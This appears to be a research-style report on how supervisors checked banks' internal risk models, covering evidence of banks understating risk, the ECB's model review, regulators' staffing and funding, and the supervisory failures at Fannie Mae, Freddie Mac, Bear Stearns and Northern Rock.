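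The approval process is demanding, and it was slow partly because supervisors lacked the resources to examine all the models at once. Many banks had more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters between them. Supervisors also cannot see how a model will perform once the bank's capital depends on its results, because they can judge it only on its record before approval.

Approval also covers only one bank at a time. To compare banks, supervisors can give them all the same imaginary portfolio, as the Basel Committee did in 1994. Because the positions are identical, any difference in the results must come from the models, the data or the rules that each country's supervisor applies.

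The Basel Committee ran two large exercises of this kind for trading models after the financial crisis. Fifteen banks took part in the first. The Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) attributes about a quarter of the variation in capital requirements for a diversified portfolio to multipliers set by supervisors rather than to the banks' models.

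The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) covers the second exercise, in which 17 banks calculated capital requirements for a set of 42 portfolios that included more complicated products. For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the capital requirement was 24% to 30% of the average. If the average were $100 million, it would not be unusual for one bank to calculate $75 million and another $125 million.

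The Committee could also trace some of the causes of the differences between banks. When it recalculated VaR with the same length of price history, the same scaling and the same method of identifying the worst 1% of days, the differences shrank by about a third. The rest arose because the banks' systems had calculated different gains and losses for the same positions on the same past dates. The models also differed in how much they reduced total risk to account for positions that partly offset one another. On the portfolio that combined everything, some reduced it by 60% and others by as much as 87%. If the separate risks added up to $100 million, a 60% reduction would leave $40 million and an 87% reduction would leave $13 million.

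A test portfolio can show that banks disagree, but not which bank is right. The Committee did not try to judge that or to say how much disagreement would be acceptable. If every bank made the same mistake, their results would match and the exercise would not detect it.

An outside benchmark can help a supervisor check a bank's model, provided it does not share the banks' mistakes. For a loan to a company, the benchmark might be a public credit rating or a commercial model. Moody's RiskCalc, for example, uses past defaults to estimate how figures in company accounts, such as debt and sales growth, relate to the chance of default. An examiner who ran such a model on a bank's borrowers could ask about every company that the bank rated as much safer than the model did. Supervisors can also compare a bank's estimates with other banks' estimates for the same borrower. US agencies have collected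 these every quarter since 2009 from the largest banks, for large loans shared by several banks. EU law requires supervisors to benchmark banks' internal models, and the European Banking Authority has published the results.

Benchmarks may discourage banks from understating risk. Behn and colleagues found less understatement for companies with a public credit rating, perhaps because a supervisor could easily spot a bank that disagreed with the rating agencies. But only 0.1% of the German companies in their data had a rating, so the evidence is only suggestive.

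Examiners can also visit the bank to resolve questions raised by the statistical checks, but this requires people who understand models. In the second test-portfolio exercise, an international team of supervisors visited six of the 17 banks, asked detailed questions about each one's model and cleared up errors in the data. The European Central Bank later relied heavily on visits when it reviewed the internal models of the banks it supervises. After a poor backtest, examiners can also ask the bank to repeat the test for each trading desk separately, which may trace the problem to a single desk or product.

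### Whether the models stayed honest

All of these checks were in place in some form when economists began testing whether banks reported their risks accurately. The best evidence comes from cases where two estimates should have been the same.

Behn and colleagues found such cases in Germany, using data for 2008 to 2012 from the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of 1,603 banks, 45 had chosen to use their own models. Because approval took years, a company might have one loan from a bank whose model already set the capital requirement and another from a bank still waiting for approval. Both banks had to estimate the chance that the company would default within a year, but a low estimate could reduce the capital requirement only for the first bank.

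For the same company in the same year, estimates used to set capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than those that were not. This reduced the capital required for a loan to a typical borrower by 12.5% to 17.5%. The loans with lower estimates were no safer, since losses on them were similar or higher. Banks also charged similar or higher interest rates on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk.

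Banks' estimates were proportionally furthest below actual defaults for the loans they rated safest. In the safest-rated quarter of loans, the average estimated default rate was 0.06% and the actual rate was 0.53%, almost nine times as high. In the riskiest-rated quarter, the actual rate was only about 1.2 times the estimate. If banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of about 76%.

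The timing helps to explain why supervisors approved models that understated risk. The gap between banks' estimates and actual outcomes came largely from new lending, as estimates for existing loans did not suddenly fall when those loans moved to an approved model. Loans made in the year after the reform turned out worse, relative to their estimates, than loans made in the year before it, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Supervisors had approved the models based on loans made before banks saved capital by understating risk. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. They suggest, for example, that banks may have had less reason to record a bad impression of a borrower when the problem did not show up in the borrower's accounts.

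Supervisors did not notice this because they examined models one at a time, so each examination covered few defaults, whereas the researchers could pool every bank's loans. Supervisors also had hundreds of models to examine, and they did not see the interest rates on individual loans, which predicted defaults better than the official estimates did.

The same pattern appears in the United States. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) used the quarterly reports on shared loans to compare each bank's risk estimate with the median for the same loan. The data covered 15 large banks and 14,870 loan facilities between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. The estimated chance of default could differ by up to one percentage point between a bank with little capital and one with plenty. For a typical loan, a gap that size changes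 the risk-weighted amount by about a third, and the capital requirement is a fixed percentage of that amount.

The link with capital remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, so it does not simply reflect some banks being more optimistic than others. It was stronger for loans to private companies, where there is less public information to check a bank's estimates against. The estimates of banks with little capital also explained less of the interest rates they charged. The evidence is weaker because some of the 15 banks were still in a trial period, in which their estimates did not yet set their capital requirement. Those banks had a reason to establish low estimates early, but nothing to gain from them immediately.

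For trading models, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, used the backtesting exceptions themselves. They collected figures for 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013, 497 quarterly observations in all. In a quarter of 63 trading days, a correct model should have 0.63 exceptions on average. The banks averaged 0.54, which looks almost perfect, but the average hides a swing from far too few to far too many:

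| Period | Average exceptions per quarter |
|---|---|
| Correct 99% model | 0.63 |
| 2002 to 2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007 to 2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010 to 2013 | 0.15 |

In calm years, the banks' models were too cautious, and a supervisor checking the exception counts in 2006 would have seen almost all green results. Problems appeared when markets became turbulent, which could just mean that no bank's model was ready for the crisis. To separate bad models from bad incentives, Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter and each bank with its own average. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, about twice the sample's average. Greater risk-taking alone cannot explain this, because a bank that takes more risk should also report a higher VaR.

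They also looked at the border between the green and yellow zones. A bank with four exceptions has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, but a bank that has just had its fifth already faces the penalty and has less reason to avoid another. The quality of its model is unlikely to change suddenly at that point. Yet banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it. The comparison is clever, but the evidence is probably limited, since there were only 16 banks and exceptions were rare outside the crisis years. Exceptions also cluster, so some banks may have crossed the line during a bad period that then continued.

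A bank can understate its risk through the way it sets up its model. Begley and colleagues found that when banks were short of equity, their reported VaR responded less to recent market swings. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, pointed to choices such as how much price history to use and how to simulate future prices, and found that banks with low equity chose less conservative methods. The rules gave banks considerable freedom over such choices, so an examiner who looked at one choice on its own might have had little to object to.

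The penalties were also badly timed. A bank that under-reports its risk when it is short of capital can hold less now, when capital is expensive to raise, and risks a higher requirement later, when it may have recovered. The incentive was worse for lending models because, as Plosser and Santos point out, there was no specified penalty for a model that performed poorly. Sizova, who also found under-reporting in a larger set of VaR data, analyses how a regulator could set capital requirements and penalties together so that banks benefit from reporting honestly.

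### Innocent reasons for disagreement

Banks' estimates can differ for good reasons. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) drew on data from more than 100 major banks and found that most of the variation in average risk weights came from differences in what the banks held. A bank that holds mostly mortgages should have a lower average risk weight than one that lends to start-ups.

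To remove that effect, the Committee asked 32 banks about the same borrowers. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky the whole group was. For the most extreme banks, this could move a capital ratio of 10% by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction, though most banks were closer to the middle. The Committee thought that one cause might be a shortage of data. Many of the borrowers were governments, banks and large companies of a kind that seldom defaults, and honest modellers can easily reach different estimates when they have so few defaults to learn from.

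Banks can disagree about the risk of a loan even when none of them consistently estimates higher or lower than the others. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) found substantial differences in nine large US banks' estimates for the same loans, but only a few banks set their estimates of default systematically higher or lower than the others. *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues) traces part of the disagreement over shared loans to differences in lenders' models, incentives and access to private information about the borrower.

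Some variety in banks' models is desirable, because a flaw in a shared model would affect every bank at once. The Committee's second report on trading models warned that the financial system could become less stable if all banks modelled risk in the same way.

The German results also have an innocent explanation, which Behn and colleagues take seriously. If several banks compete to lend to a company, the one whose model gives the lowest estimate of the risk can offer the best terms and will often win the loan. It then accumulates borrowers whose risk its model underestimates. This "winner's curse" would fit the finding that the problem lay in new loans. It fits less well with the higher interest rates, which suggest that the bank judged the risk more realistically when it set the price. Behn and colleagues also say that their paper is not about outright fraud.

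One piece of evidence that banks deliberately understate risk looks weaker than it first appears. Under the Basel formula, a small cut in the estimated chance of default saves more capital on a safe borrower than on a risky one. Behn and colleagues argue that banks trying to save capital would therefore understate risk most for safe borrowers, and found that they did. Plosser and Santos argue from the same formula that banks need a bigger cut on risky borrowers to save the same amount, and found more understatement for those borrowers. The findings may be compatible, since a cut can be larger in percentage points but smaller as a proportion of the estimate. But if the same formula can predict either pattern, finding one is not strong evidence of intent.

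The link with capital is harder to explain by lack of data, private information or differences in method. These would make estimates vary, but would not obviously make them lower at banks that are short of capital. Three studies found the link in different countries, types of business and data sets. Intent would matter a great deal if a supervisor wanted to punish someone, but it matters less for a bank's safety, because the bank has too little capital whether or not it lowered its estimates on purpose.

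### Limits on what a model can save

Behn and colleagues doubt that it would help for supervisors to build the models themselves. They expect this would reduce bias, but that banks would still learn which loans' risk the official model underestimates and adjust their lending accordingly. The Basel Committee mostly kept banks' models but reduced their influence.

For trading, it proposed in October 2013 to fix more of the settings that banks had been free to choose, limit the credit for diversification and approve models desk by desk. It also proposed to replace VaR in the capital formula with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, and to stop banks using their own models for certain complex securitised products. For lending, it agreed a package in 2017 that raised the minimum values for estimates of default and gave more detailed instructions for making them.

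The 2017 package also introduced the output floor, which limits how much a bank's models can reduce its total capital requirement. The bank calculates its total risk-weighted assets with both its approved models and the standard method that other banks use. It must then use the larger of the modelled total and 72.5% of the standard total. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. With a capital requirement of 8%, it needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.8 billion.

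A supervisor can enforce the floor without understanding the models, as with the backtesting count. But the floor only limits the damage from a bad model. If the models give €80 billion when an accurate figure would be €95 billion, the bank is still above the floor, so the floor does not correct the error. The floor also penalises some banks whose models are right. A bank that lends only to very safe companies may have an accurate total below 72.5% of the standard one, and once the floor applies, it saves little or no capital by choosing safer borrowers. The standard method treats most unrated companies alike, a weakness that led the Committee to allow models for lending.

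Countries have not adopted the package in the same way. Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III*, which compares the rules in the EU, the UK and the United States, calls the result "fragmented". US agencies were still proposing changes to their capital rules in March 2026, according to a law firm's summary on a Columbia Law School blog.

A floor also has to be independent of the models it limits. In the second test-portfolio exercise, the Basel Committee looked at an older floor for complex securitised products. Banks calculated that floor partly with their own lending models, and their results varied even more than those of the trading models it was meant to limit.

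## What staff, money and time did model supervision take?

Supervisors need few specialists to count backtesting exceptions but many more to work out why a model is wrong. American and European supervisors hired specialists, borrowed them from other departments and brought them in from consultancies, but often still had too few.

### The OCC's economists

The OCC split the work between specialists and ordinary examiners. The specialists were PhD-level economists in its Risk Analysis Division. When it issued its validation guidance in May 2000, the OCC (2000) said that they examined some of the most complex models at most large banks and at some smaller ones. By then, every OCC examination included a look at how the bank validated and tested its models. An examiner could find out that a bank had no independent validator, or had ignored one, without following the mathematics, and the OCC could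 send an economist if the mathematics was the problem.

The economists specialised further, with each modelling expert covering one of about a dozen lines of business, according to *Michael Carhill*, American Banker's profile of one of the unit's directors. Carhill joined the OCC in 1991 and became deputy director for market risk modelling in 1995, so the OCC was building this expertise before the Basel Committee let banks use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. The unit later had four divisions, covering commercial credit, retail credit, market risk and compliance risk, according to *Chau Do*, the OCC's profile of a later head.

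Central Banking's *Brain drain at OCC raises concerns about US model supervision* reports that the unit had around 60 to 80 financial economists when it faced heavy staff cuts. There seems to be no public headcount for the 1990s or 2000s, so it is hard to say how fast the unit grew.

The OCC unit's 60 to 80 economists were a large group for a regulator, but they could closely study only a fraction of banks' models in any year, because the OCC supervises several of the world's largest banks and one bank can have more than 100 models. The unit depended on ordinary examiners to notice where a bank's checks on its models looked weak.

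### The ECB's review of internal models

The European Central Bank (ECB) became the supervisor of the euro area's largest banks in 2014. It took over hundreds of models that national authorities had approved, often under different readings of the same rules. At the start of 2016 it launched the Targeted Review of Internal Models to find out whether the models met the legal requirements and gave comparable results.

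The ECB's review of banks' internal models took more than five years. *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes about 15 months of preparation, in which experts agreed on what the rules meant and wrote a common set of tests. Teams then carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks between the second quarter of 2017 and the end of 2019. The investigations covered nearly all the approved models for trading and for counterparty risk, the danger that the other side of a trade fails to pay. There were too many lending models to investigate them all, so the ECB chose the ones that mattered most or seemed to perform worst, which covered 66% of the lending in scope.

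In early 2017, close to 90 people at the ECB and the national authorities were working on the project. The ECB expected that year's more than 100 on-site investigations to involve about 800 people, including outside consultants, and to last about 11 weeks each. If each person joined one investigation, a team had about eight members and spent roughly two person-years at the bank. As a rough estimate, 200 investigations would then take about 400 person-years, not counting the time needed to compare the reports and draft decisions. National authorities staffed most of the investigations, according to the ECB's *FAQ on the Targeted Review of Internal Models*.

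In 2017 the ECB spent €45.1 million on outside consultants for the review, about a tenth of the €436.7 million it spent on all banking supervision. It launched 92 of the investigations that year, so it spent about half a million euros on consultants for each, although part of the money went on central project work. The ECB does not appear to have published a total cost for the review, and a full figure would also include the salaries that national authorities paid.

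The teams found serious faults almost everywhere they looked:

| Type of model | Investigations | Share with at least one serious finding |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to consumers and smaller businesses | 85 | 67% on the chance of default; 95% on losses after default, where reviewed |
| Loans to larger companies and banks, and specialised lending | 76 | 96% on the chance of default or losses after default |
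| Trading | 31 | About 60% on the method for value at risk |
| Counterparty risk | 8 | 60% on validation and governance |

The teams recorded more than 5,800 findings in total and rated about 30% of them as high or very high in severity. Some of these arose because national supervisors had read a requirement differently or because nobody had explained it clearly, rather than from modelling errors.

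The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models, but it attached conditions to many of them. Of the 253 decisions it had issued or was about to issue, 74% restricted a model or adjusted its results. Together with model changes that the ECB approved during the review, these restrictions added about €275 billion to banks' risk-weighted assets, a rise of 12% for the models examined. At a capital requirement of 8%, banks would need about €22 billion more capital.

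National supervisors had already approved these models, and the banks were supposed to validate them regularly. The review suggests that both checks missed a great deal, and that thorough visits find problems that paperwork does not. The ECB concluded that on-site work was the most effective way to detect a weak model, though it was judging its own project. The rise in risk-weighted assets is better evidence than the number of findings, because it cost the banks something. But it reflects what the ECB thought the models had missed, and later data on defaults and losses would be needed to show whether the corrected models are accurate.

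Fixing faults took even longer. More than 40% of the ECB's orders to fix a fault gave the bank 12 to 18 months, and about a third gave it more. When a fault made the capital requirement too low, the ECB imposed a restriction or a more cautious calculation until the bank fixed it.

### A shortage that outlasted the review

Before the review began, the ECB had too few model specialists to keep up with banks' requests. Banks change their models constantly and need permission for every major change. During the review, the ECB relied heavily on consultants and moved inspectors from other work. To save effort, it also combined 81 of the 200 investigations with examinations of changes that banks had requested.

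Consultancies could have conflicts of interest, since they might also be advising the banks under review. The ECB's contracts required firms to keep their teams separate and barred them from related assignments for a time afterwards. ECB staff also checked for conflicting work before assigning a firm to a bank.

After the review ended, requests for approval of model changes increased because banks had to correct the problems the teams had found. The ECB planned to add staff and to reduce the work by ranking requests more strictly, reviewing less important models from its own offices and encouraging banks to use fewer models.

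The ECB was still short of staff. In its reply to a report by the EU's auditors, the ECB (2023) acknowledged that in 2021 it could not find staff for 10% of the priority investigations in one category and 26% in another. It had since won approval for 43 permanent posts in 2023, and some more in later years, to bring inspection and model work in-house. It expected to do this without raising the fees it charges banks, which suggests that permanent experts cost no more than the consultants they replace. Permanent staff also keep their knowledge within the ECB. In 2024 the ECB launched 78 model investigations, according to PwC Legal, about half as many as in 2017, when the review was at its busiest.

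### The Federal Reserve's own models

The Federal Reserve checks banks' models and has also built its own. It uses them for stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose, and how much capital it would have left, in a hypothetical recession. Congress made annual tests compulsory for large banks in 2010. In the 2014–15 round, the Federal Reserve tested 31 banking groups, using each group's financial data and the same economic scenarios for all. A supervisor with its own model does not have to accept a bank's estimate of its losses, but it takes on model risk itself.

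The Federal Reserve's banking supervision division said its own models should meet SR 11-7, the standard it had set for banks in 2011. It organised the work much as it expected a bank to, with one group overseeing the people who built the models and a separate Model Validation Unit overseeing the people who checked them. Both groups reported to the division's director. A council of outside academics advised the validators on how well their programme worked.

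Staffing was the weak point. *The Board Identified Areas of Improvement for Its Supervisory Stress Testing Model* (2015), an evaluation by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General, describes a validation team of about 85 people from across the Federal Reserve System, all of whom had other jobs. They had two months for their reviews. Some judged whether a model's theory and performance were sound, and others checked whether its builders had properly controlled changes to it. The builders had to respond to every critical finding before the model went into use, and the reviewers then had three weeks to check the response.

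In March 2014 the Federal Reserve's validation unit compared its practices with those of the banks. Large banks generally had full-time, year-round validators, which the unit considered the biggest difference. Another internal review that year found fundamental weaknesses in how the Federal Reserve governed its models, and noted that examiners would typically have demanded action from a bank with similar problems.

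One reviewer told the watchdog that very few people in the whole Federal Reserve System could validate a particular model, and that one of them was about to retire. The unit kept no list of who could validate which models. Reviewers also could not validate changes that model builders made late in the annual cycle, because the reviewers had gone back to their normal jobs by then.

The Federal Reserve decided to move validation to a smaller, mostly full-time team at its Minneapolis bank by the end of 2016. That gave reviewers more time, but a fresh look at a model is harder to arrange when only a few people understand it. Six of the ten reviewers interviewed stressed the need for such fresh looks over the years.

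The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the stress tests and found that the Federal Reserve had not focused on the risk in its system of models as a whole (GAO, 2016). Each bank's result combines estimates of several kinds of loss and income. The error in each model may be tolerable, but if the errors all point the same way, the bank's estimated capital could be badly wrong. Validators who look at one model at a time may not notice.

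The GAO made 15 recommendations to the Federal Reserve. One problem behind them was that the Federal Reserve had not analysed whether one severe scenario was enough. The GAO noted this again in 2019, when eight recommendations were still open. Five were still open in 2020, when the GAO wrote that the Federal Reserve still had no process for communicating how uncertain its capital estimates were and had not stated how much uncertainty it would tolerate. The Federal Reserve is one of the best-resourced supervisors in the world, yet it took years to meet standards like those it applied to banks.

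### Fees, pay and research

Much of this hiring was possible because the banks paid for it. The OCC receives no appropriations from Congress and gets most of its money by charging the banks it supervises, as its *Validation of Credit Rating and Scoring Models* (2006) explains. The ECB charged banks €425.0 million in 2017. Each bank's bill depends largely on its size and risk, so the biggest banks, whose models need the most attention, pay the most. A regulator funded this way can start an expensive review without competing with other public services for tax money.

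Fees do not guarantee staff, however. The ECB's governing body decided to hold the cost of supervision steady from 2023, with exceptions for new tasks, and the OCC's economists faced cuts even though bank fees funded their jobs.

Bank regulators can also pay more than most of the civil service. A 1989 law, the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act, let the OCC and several other US financial regulators set salaries outside the ordinary federal scale. It also required them to try to keep their pay comparable.

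Besides pay, the OCC offered economists the chance to publish working papers. It advertised this in a 2004 recruitment notice, along with posts for both beginners and experienced researchers. The OCC's *Data and Analytical Solutions* describes original research as a way for staff to maintain and extend their expertise. The chance to publish probably helped recruitment too, because an economist who keeps publishing can still return to a university. The OCC also drew on a university economist, Nicholas Kiefer of Cornell, who was attached to its Risk Analysis Division in 2006.

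Despite these advantages, regulators faced a growing pay gap with the finance industry. In *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry*, published in 2012, Thomas Philippon and Ariell Reshef found that until 1990 people in US finance earned about the same as people with similar education elsewhere. By 2006 they earned 50% more on average, and top executives in finance earned 250% more than their counterparts in other industries. The gap opened in the same years that supervisors began to need modellers. A regulator that matched typical private-sector pay for an economist would still have offered much less than a bank. The study covers the whole industry, so it does not show the gap for model specialists, which may well have been larger.

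### Staff who move between regulators and banks

With that pay gap, many regulators will eventually work for banks. The usual fear is that an examiner will go easy on a bank in the hope of a job there. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi looked for signs of this in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), using a large collection of publicly available CVs to trace the careers of US federal and state bank regulators.

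Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that when regulators in a state took more enforcement action, more people moved both into and out of regulation. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, more regulators should instead leave for the private sector when enforcement is weak. The researchers think "regulatory schooling" is a better explanation, meaning that regulators learn how complicated rules work and banks pay for that knowledge, especially when regulators are being strict.

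This is reassuring about only one kind of capture. Statistics on whole states cannot rule out that some examiners did favours for a future employer. Schooling also gives people who profit from understanding complicated rules a reason to keep them complicated. But movement between the two sides is useful too, because a modeller who has worked at a bank knows where people hide problems, and a former examiner who becomes a bank's validator knows what a supervisor will ask.

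Staff turnover reduced regulators' capacity. Regulators lost more people to the private sector in economic booms, when supervisors most need staff with the skill to question a bank's models. People also stayed in regulation for less time than they used to, particularly the better educated.

### The banks' own validators

The largest part of the workforce was probably the validators employed by the banks rather than by regulators. There appears to be no official figure for their number or cost in either the United States or the euro area. The best evidence of scale is indirect and comes from the Federal Reserve, which found that large banks generally employed validators full time.

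Jeffrey Brown, a senior OCC official and former head of the Risk Analysis Division, opened a 2006 OCC workshop for banks by calling model validation "ongoing, critically dependent on expertise, and costly". In a session on data and processes, Michael Carhill said that specialists mostly argue about whether a model's predictions are right, but most of the resources go into checking its data and code. He argued that these checks, unlike predictions, can come close to perfection.

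The workshop was a cheap way to add capacity, since a few dozen specialists cannot inspect every model but can teach the people who do. Over two days, the OCC's economists took managers and practitioners through building, testing and monitoring a credit model, using a disguised case based on practice at several large national banks.

Hiring validators did not ensure good validation. In the ECB's review, the way banks organised and ran validation was one of the most common subjects of criticism outside the models themselves. Every bank in that part of the review received a letter with recommendations, and some received binding orders. The ECB concluded in 2021 that banks still needed to strengthen their independent validators, 25 years after the Basel Committee first made independent control a condition of using internal models.

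## Where did the supervision of financial models fail, and why?

Supervisors that had specialists, legal powers and years of experience have still missed serious faults in models, or noticed them and done too little. Official inquiries and researchers have reconstructed several of these failures in enough detail to compare what the supervisor knew with what it did.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: a model left to age

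Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy US mortgages from lenders or guarantee them against default. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans. In 1992 Congress had created a small agency, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to supervise them, and told it to set part of their capital requirement with a stress test. OFHEO built its own model for the test.

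The test calculated whether each company would still have capital after ten bad years. It assumed that interest rates would rise or fall sharply and that losses would resemble the worst regional losses OFHEO could find, on loans made in four southern states in 1983 and 1984. The model predicted defaults from facts such as the age of a loan, its size relative to the value of the house, and the chance that the borrower now owed more than the house was worth. OFHEO took almost a decade to finish the rule. When it took effect in 2002, three prominent economists, writing in a series published by Fannie Mae, said that if the companies met the standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero".

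Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac met their regulator's risk-based capital requirement in all 24 quarters that it was in force. In September 2008 the government took control of both companies because they were insolvent, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the part of the model that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated this part from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. Even with the actual path of house prices and interest rates as inputs, it predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default within two years. The real figure was about 2% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008.

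The link between debt and default had grown stronger. In data from before 2000, a loan for more than 90% of a house's value was about four times as likely to default as a loan for less than 60%. In data from 2001 to 2008, it was 16 times as likely.

Re-estimating the model every quarter cut its errors by about half after 2006. Adding local unemployment and more detailed house prices helped further. The researchers then put each version through OFHEO's official scenario and compared the expected losses with the legal minimum capital for guarantees, $0.45 per $100 of loans:

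| Version of the model | When expected losses first exceeded the minimum | Expected loss per $100 of loans at the time of the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | $0.51 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | $1.70 |
| Re-estimated, with added data | Near the end of 2007 | About $3.70 |

An up-to-date model would therefore have given OFHEO about nine months' more warning, and a harsher scenario would have given it longer. OFHEO assumed that house prices would rise slightly for two and a half years and then fall 11% from their peak, but national prices fell almost 18%. Using actual prices, the best version of the model showed a shortfall in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the takeover. Nobody knew those prices in advance, and Frame and colleagues do not blame OFHEO for failing to predict the size of the crash. They do criticise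 it for assuming that prices would rise at first, because loans are most likely to default in their first few years.

Even the improved test covered only loans the companies already held. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them. Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO in 2002 to leave out future loans because any assumptions about them would be speculative.

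OFHEO left the model alone for so long because it was written into a formal rule, not because the agency lacked modelling skill. The law required that anyone with the right data be able to repeat the test, so OFHEO published every equation and parameter in the rule. Any material change to the model then meant changing the rule. The companies could calculate their capital requirement in advance and were free to take risks that the model measured badly.

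The companies also had considerable political power. They spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, while OFHEO depended on Congress for its annual budget. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, its initial 2005 budget required it to replace its director before receiving the money. Frame and colleagues infer that OFHEO's staff would have been reluctant to make changes that hurt the companies. That is plausible, although they do not identify an instance of anyone blocking a proposed stricter model.

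### Bear Stearns: approval before checking

In November 2005 the investment bank Bear Stearns joined a voluntary programme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Bear Stearns agreed to let the SEC supervise the whole group instead of only its brokerage firms, and in return those firms could calculate their capital with their own models. Joining also satisfied a European Union demand that such groups have a supervisor for the whole business. The SEC directly supervised five large investment banks under the programme, with about 25 staff.

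According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), the SEC approved four of the five firms, including Bear Stearns, before it had finished inspecting them. The inspections were supposed to verify the firms' applications and check that their risk controls worked. The SEC approved Bear Stearns before inspectors had sent the firm their formal letter describing the problems they had found.

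SEC staff knew a good deal about those problems. Bear Stearns was investing more and more in mortgage securities, sometimes beyond its internal limits, but its risk managers were mainly experts in exotic derivatives. They were short of staff and behind on reviewing the mortgage models. The people who validated models sat at the same desk as those who built them and the traders who used them. The firm's VaR did not capture the risk that investors would demand much higher returns on mortgages without government-backed guarantees. The traders also used different models from those that produced the VaR figures the SEC received, so the figures did not necessarily reflect the risks the traders thought they were taking.

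Albert Kyle, a finance professor who advised the inspector general, concluded that Bear Stearns never finished the model reviews it should have done before the subprime mortgage crisis began in early 2007. In the spring of 2006, SEC staff discussed trouble at one of the firm's subsidiaries. Kyle thought they had identified exactly the kinds of risk that would hit the US mortgage market within a year. But the staff did not press the firm to add a collapse of that market to its stress scenarios or to reduce its exposure.

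The SEC also failed to follow up on some of its own findings. In March 2007 the chairman, Christopher Cox, moved responsibility for inspections from one office to another. The new office assumed that the old one would follow up on its earlier findings, but the old office thought this was no longer its job. By September 2008 the new office had not completed any inspections.

Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, when lenders refused to renew even loans secured by good collateral. JPMorgan Chase bought it with financing from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. According to its own figures, Bear Stearns had met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements throughout. The inspector general blamed the SEC for failing to act on known risks, but did not claim that this caused the collapse.

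The SEC division that ran the programme called the audit fundamentally flawed, complaining that the auditors had relied on informal staff notes and that Kyle had spent only three hours with its staff. It also compared itself to a town that builds a ten-foot levee where the standard requires eight feet, and then faces a fifteen-foot storm surge. That is a reasonable defence of the liquidity rules, since the SEC said that no regulatory model at the time considered that secured lending might disappear completely. But the SEC could have demanded the unfinished model reviews under any standard, so the comparison defends that failure poorly. Cox put more blame on the programme being voluntary, because a firm that disliked the SEC's demands could leave.

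### Northern Rock: good marks for the wrong risk

Northern Rock grew rapidly into Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender, with assets of more than £100 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009). It could not raise enough from savers to fund this growth, so it also borrowed heavily from financial markets.

In June 2007 Northern Rock's supervisor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), allowed the bank to use its own credit models to calculate its capital requirement under Basel II. The previous rules had given most ordinary mortgages the same risk weight, half that of a normal company loan, but a bank's own models could set it much lower. On 25 July, less than four weeks after the approval, Northern Rock announced that the benefits of Basel II would let it raise its interim dividend by 30%, as quoted in *northern rock interesting angle*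 (2007) on the blog Not a Sheep Maybe Goat.

Within weeks the bank could no longer borrow what it needed. On 13 September the BBC reported that the bank had asked the Bank of England for emergency support, and the next day customers queued outside branches to withdraw their savings. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* calls this the first bank run in the United Kingdom since Victorian times. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

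The credit models did not cause the run. They estimated how many borrowers would fail to repay, so even an accurate model would not have predicted Northern Rock's immediate problem, which was that its own lenders had stopped lending. The approval still did harm, because it encouraged the bank to pay out capital shortly before it needed all the confidence it could get. The House of Commons Treasury Committee mainly blamed the directors for a reckless business model, but it also said that the FSA should not have let the bank weaken its balance sheet while the FSA was worried about liquidity.

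The bank's data may not have been reliable either. In 2010 the FSA fined former executives over misreported mortgage arrears, after finding that the bank had left about 1,900 loans out of its figures. A credit model depends on such records, and a supervisor who reviews only the model's mathematics will not notice that bad loans are missing from them.

The FSA's internal auditors found that its supervisors had paid the bank too little attention. The Independent listed their four main criticisms: the supervisors did not follow up on weaknesses in the business model, managers did not review the supervisors' work properly, the team had too few people, and the FSA did not make full use of the information it had. Between January 2005 and August 2007 the team held only eight of the regular meetings meant to keep it in close contact with the bank. According to *FSA's many failings* (Pollock, 2008),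 there was just one set of meetings after February 2006.

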